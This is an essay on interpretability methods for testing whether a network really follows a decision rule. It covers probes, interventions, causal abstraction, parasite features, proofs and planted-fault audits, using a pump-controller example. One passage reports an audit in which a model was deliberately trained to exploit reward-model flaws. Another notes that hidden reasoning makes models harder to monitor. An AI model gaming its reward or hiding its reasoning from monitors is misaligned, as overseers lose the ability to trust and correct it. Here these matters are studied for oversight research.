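Kutasov and colleagues could not tell from their models' outputs whether the models had learned principles or a character to imitate. A researcher can examine a network's activations to settle such a question. Some methods show only that the activations contain a certain quantity. Others show that changing the quantity changes the decision, and the most demanding test whether the decision changes as it would under a particular algorithm.

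### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a quantity from a network's activations. Suppose a language model controls the pump and must estimate the probability of a leak from sensor reports. A researcher collects many reports for which the right probability is known, records the activations h at one layer as the model reads each report, and fits weights w and a constant c so that w · h + c approximates that probability. The weights define a direction in activation space along which the model's belief in a leak seems to rise. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a simpler version, which averages a model's activations over many contexts that involve cats and treats the result as the direction for cats.

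If the probe predicts well on new reports, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it. In the pump problem, a successful probe for the belief would not distinguish the expected-utility rule from the shortcut of avoiding the more expensive error, because the shortcut also needs the probability when both errors cost the same. A probe for the threshold a/(a + b) may be more informative, but a powerful one could calculate the threshold itself from a and b, which every controller receives as inputs.

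In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note that researchers never agreed on how complex a probe may be before it starts learning the task instead of reading information from the network. Some tried to control for how much a probe could memorize, and others weighed its accuracy against its complexity.

### Interventions and causal abstraction

In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations while the network runs and observes the effect on the output. The researcher can delete a direction, push the activations along it, or replace their value with one from another input. If the output changes, the altered state can influence it, which a probe cannot show. The experiments on Gemma's confidence used interventions. But a push can change a decision without revealing what the altered state represents. And if the output stays the same, the network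 may have compensated for the missing part.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists three conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to be wrong. A probe tests the first condition, and an intervention helps to test the second. The third helps to diagnose errors. For example, if the evidence supports a 0.3 chance of a leak but the model's state represents a 0.6 chance, the model will wrongly shut down the pump at costs (2, 3), even though it may weigh the costs correctly.

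Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and runs it on two inputs, called the base and the source. In the base run, the researcher replaces one variable's value with its value from the source run and calculates the new output. The researcher then makes the same swap in the part of the network mapped to that variable and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. A high score means that, on the cases tested and under the chosen mapping, the network responds to swaps as the algorithm would.

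Networks seldom keep a variable in a single neuron, so the researcher also has to find where it is. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a common method, distributed alignment search, which uses training to find directions along which swaps have the predicted effects. For one direction r of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h_base + (r · h_source − r · h_base) r.

This moves the base state to the source's position along r and leaves everything perpendicular to r alone.

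In one application, a network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. The researchers found directions in the network's activation space that corresponded to these intermediate results, but no sets of neurons that did.

### Swapping a belief

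Suppose the language model reads a report that supports a 0.3 chance of a leak, at costs (2, 3). During the run, the researcher replaces the model's belief state with the one from a report that supports a 0.6 chance. The expected-utility rule has a threshold of 0.4 at these costs, so a model that follows it switches from holding to acting. A model that follows the shortcut acts in both cases. The table adds two more swaps and the patched shortcut, which uses the correct threshold at (2, 3) but avoids the costlier error at every other pair of costs.

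| Swap | Expected-utility rule | Shortcut | Patched shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief from 0.3 to 0.6, costs (2, 3) | Hold → act | Act → act | Hold → act |
| Belief from 0.3 to 0.38, costs (2, 3) | Hold → hold | Act → act | Hold → hold |
| Costs from (2, 3) to (3, 2), belief 0.8 | Act → act | Act → hold | Act → hold |

The first swap alone can't distinguish the expected-utility rule from the patched shortcut, so the researcher has to swap the costs too. If the model received the probability as an input, as the original controller did, it would be easier to change that input. Swapping is useful when the model forms its own belief from a report, because a report that supports a probability of 0.6 may differ from one that supports 0.3 in other ways, such as more alarming wording.

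To locate the belief state, the researcher needs reports in which the probability and the costs vary independently. If the costs were always (1, 1), a belief above 0.5 would always go with a decision to act, so the search might find the decision instead of the belief. A source run at other costs can separate the two. At (3, 1), for example, the threshold is 0.75, so a model with a belief of 0.6 holds. Moving that belief into the run at (2, 3) should make the model act, but moving the decision would leave it holding.

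The swap can fail to change the decision even if the model weighs costs properly, because the model may store its probability estimate in several places or use the report again when it decides. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, unless the same swap changes the probability that the model states.

A successful swap can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can combine two unrelated directions, one that only distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output. Suppose, for example, that a controller looks up every choice in a table. One number in its state is −0.5 for "hold" and +0.5 for "act", and its sign determines the action. Another is −1 when the evidence supports 0.3 and +1 when it supports 0.6, but nothing later in the network uses it.

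States are written here with the unused number first. The base run at (2, 3) has the state (−1, −0.5), and the source run at (3, 1) has the state (1, −0.5). A swap along the diagonal between the two directions adds 1 to both numbers in the base run's state, giving (0, 0.5). The controller then acts, as the expected-utility rule requires, although it has not weighed anything. More varied swaps would reveal this. If the base run is also at (3, 1), the controller should hold at a belief of 0.6, but the diagonal swap makes it act.

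Sutter and Yao's team found what appears to be a real case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, as it added two-digit numbers. They tested whether the model uses a variable for carrying the one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The team found two dimensions of the activations in which such copying worked well. But deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it apparently didn't need them to add. This test isn't conclusive, because the model might have compensated for the deletion.

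The mapping behind this result was linear and only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations alone can produce parasite features under stricter conditions. They suggest checking where the unaltered inputs lie to tell real features from parasite features. For a real grammatical number feature, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the parasite cases, both groups lay in a neutral region, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

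### Several ways to add

Arithmetic is a good test of these methods because researchers know the correct answers and can describe several ways to reach them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found networks that treat numbers as angles and add them, a method called the Clock. For example, 8 is 240° and 6 is 180°, and their sum of 420° is the same angle as 60°, which is 2.

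Networks with a similar structure often used another method, the Pizza, which depends on the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint of 8 and 6, for example, lies towards 7. For every pair that adds up to 2, the midpoint lies towards either 7 or 1, unless the numbers are exactly opposite, like 4 and 10, in which case it is the centre and gives no direction. A network can cover such gaps with another copy of the method that arranges the numbers differently, and the researchers found that networks often ran several imperfect copies in parallel. As the researchers varied the networks' width and attention, the learned method switched abruptly between the Pizza and the earlier method.

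The two methods may be the same at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. Whether two networks compute a sum in the same way therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The same is true of the pump rule, so a researcher has to decide beforehand which differences between computations matter.

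Larger models also do not all seem to add the same way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that they add with the Clock method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, where the Clock method would seem natural.

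Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum. Another computes its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together, the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

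The model can learn that description of addition from text people write, but it had to develop its own way of adding within its layers. A model could similarly give a textbook account of comparing expected costs after choosing in some other way. The evidence concerns an explanation given afterwards, so it is of little use for judging calculations that a model writes out as it goes and then relies on. Tracing circuits is also slow. Anthropic estimated in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

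### Whether there is one right explanation

Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to causal abstraction. They prove that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network that meets some fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that the network gives the algorithm's outputs on the inputs considered, is large enough, and keeps all the information about its input in every layer.

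The mapping itself can then recover the input from the activations, calculate whatever the algorithm would calculate, and put the network into a state that produces the required output. The pump controller's shortcut gives the same outputs as the expected-utility rule on its three training cost pairs. If the controller meets the other conditions, some mapping would therefore make it appear to compare expected costs.

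Experiments have found such mappings in practice. In one task, a language model had to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the person who receives something. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With linear mappings, interchange accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task during training.

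Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found too many explanations even without elaborate mappings. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible circuits, meaning parts that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network.

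The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This fits the earlier finding about varied training, since a function with two binary inputs has only four input combinations, and many different computations can produce the right outputs for all four.

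One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Those who want a single explanation could require it to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) looks for a different kind of condition. It notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where each variable is represented.

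*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but argues that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do on new inputs and after further training. A contrived mapping is unlikely to do this. Sutter and Minder's team found that a flexible mapping had low accuracy on names it had not been fitted to. By contrast, in work cited by the philosophical paper, variables located with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

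I find no reason in these results to give up the belief swap, but they do dictate how to run it.

The researcher should keep the mapping simple, fit it on some cost pairs and some kinds of report, then test it unchanged on others.

### Proofs and planted faults

For a small network, a proof can replace sampling. Running the original pump controller on all 1,010,000 cases would prove its choices correct without explaining them. When there are too many cases to run, the proof has to use the network's structure. Suppose an analyst shows from the weights that, for every p and all costs up to 100, the controller computes a number within 0.1 of pb − (1 − p)a and acts exactly when that number is at least zero. The controller can then choose wrongly only if the two expected costs are within 0.1 of each other, so no mistake can add more than 0.1 to the expected cost. This bound holds for every cost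 pair in the range, including those absent from training.

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The shorter proofs required understanding more about how the networks worked, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model weighs downsides correctly.

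"Verified" often means something weaker than the word suggests. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) uses it for circuits whose role has empirical support. The paper studies addition, where rare cases matter. In 55555 + 44445, for example, a carry passes through every digit, which happens in only 0.002% of five-digit sums. A random test of 10,000 sums would include such a case only about one time in five. A researcher can examine the circuit to check for a mechanism that handles these cases.

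In an audit that tests investigators' methods, one team deliberately trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score its answers. Three of four teams discovered this objective. The fourth could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data. The successful teams used several kinds of evidence, so the result doesn't show that examining activations alone would have been enough.

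An audit for decision rules could work similarly. A developer would train some controllers to follow the expected-utility rule and others to follow the shortcut, then ask auditors to sort them using only activations and the three original cost pairs. The developer could then check their verdicts at (2, 3). Success would show that the method detects this shortcut in this kind of network, though a shortcut that arises by accident might look different inside.

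### Progress and setbacks in 2026

Large models have been much harder to explain than small ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers had hoped to list a model's concepts by finding combinations of neurons that stand for them. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different lists from the same model, and a combination labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. Using the lists for practical tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

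In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath them. The team reads these representations with the Jacobian lens, which averages the effects of small changes in activations over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisier positions and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. A tool like this might reveal an expected cost that the model never writes down, and an intervention could then test whether the model's choice depends on it.

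In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that individual neurons are far easier to understand than most researchers had believed. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls the work important but warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with a much lower earlier figure, and that interpretability is far from solved. Knowing what each neuron responds to would make it easier to find where a model represents a cost, but a researcher would still have to work out how the model combines costs with beliefs.

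Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. It now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying model cognition at other levels of detail.

One reason to test the computation inside the network is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate what models were "thinking" when they misbehaved. Lindsey adds that the team needs interpretability to catch such behaviour as it happens and to anticipate how training will shape models' alignment.

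The change of direction makes it less likely that researchers will soon have a complete account of how a large model decides. The belief swap doesn't need such an account, only the states that represent the belief and the costs, and a prediction of what each swap should do.

### Applying the rule outside the network

A developer can also move the final step of the decision out of the network. The model reads the sensor reports and outputs a probability p. A few lines of ordinary code then read the costs from a separate record and shut the pump down if p ≥ a/(a + b). In Taylor's terms, this moves the comparison from the subsystem to the top level, where people can read it.

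Given p, the code chooses correctly at (2, 3) and at every other pair of positive costs. If the owner learns that needless shutdowns cost 1 more than the records show, changing one number corrects every threshold without retraining. In Yamin and colleagues' experiments, costs in the prompt shifted the model's probability. The developer can prevent this by leaving the costs out of the prompt.

The probability is still the model's responsibility. Suppose the model reports q when the evidence supports p. If both are on the same side of the threshold, the error does no harm. Otherwise the extra expected cost is

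(a + b) × |p − a/(a + b)|,

which is never more than (a + b) × |p − q|. At (2, 3), reporting 0.45 instead of 0.3 leads to a needless shutdown and an extra expected cost of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If a needless shutdown costs 1 and a missed leak costs 999, reporting 0.0005 instead of 0.01 has an extra expected cost of 1,000 × 0.009 = 9. High stakes therefore require accuracy at very low probabilities, where there are few events to learn from.

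If the developer trains the model with a score that depends only on the code's choices at costs (1, 1), reports of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score, so training doesn't teach the model to distinguish them. Scoring p with a proper scoring rule avoids this, but the model can still learn a shortcut for the probability, like the network that forecast rain from a decimal point. And if a model reports 0.45 because it favours a shutdown for some other reason, the code can't detect that.

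The developer must decide which probabilities the code requests. For the pump, a single probability of a leak is enough, because shutting the pump down provides no evidence about whether it was already leaking. In Newcomb's problem, code that requests a single probability that the million is in the box applies causal decision theory, while code that requests a separate probability for each action applies evidential decision theory. Writing the code makes the developer's choice of theory explicit but doesn't justify it.

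Someone also has to list the possible actions and outcomes. That is easy for a pump with two settings. An agent that writes software or plans a research project has too many options for a developer to list, so the model will probably propose the options and predict their consequences. The code can then pick the best plan only from those the model proposed.
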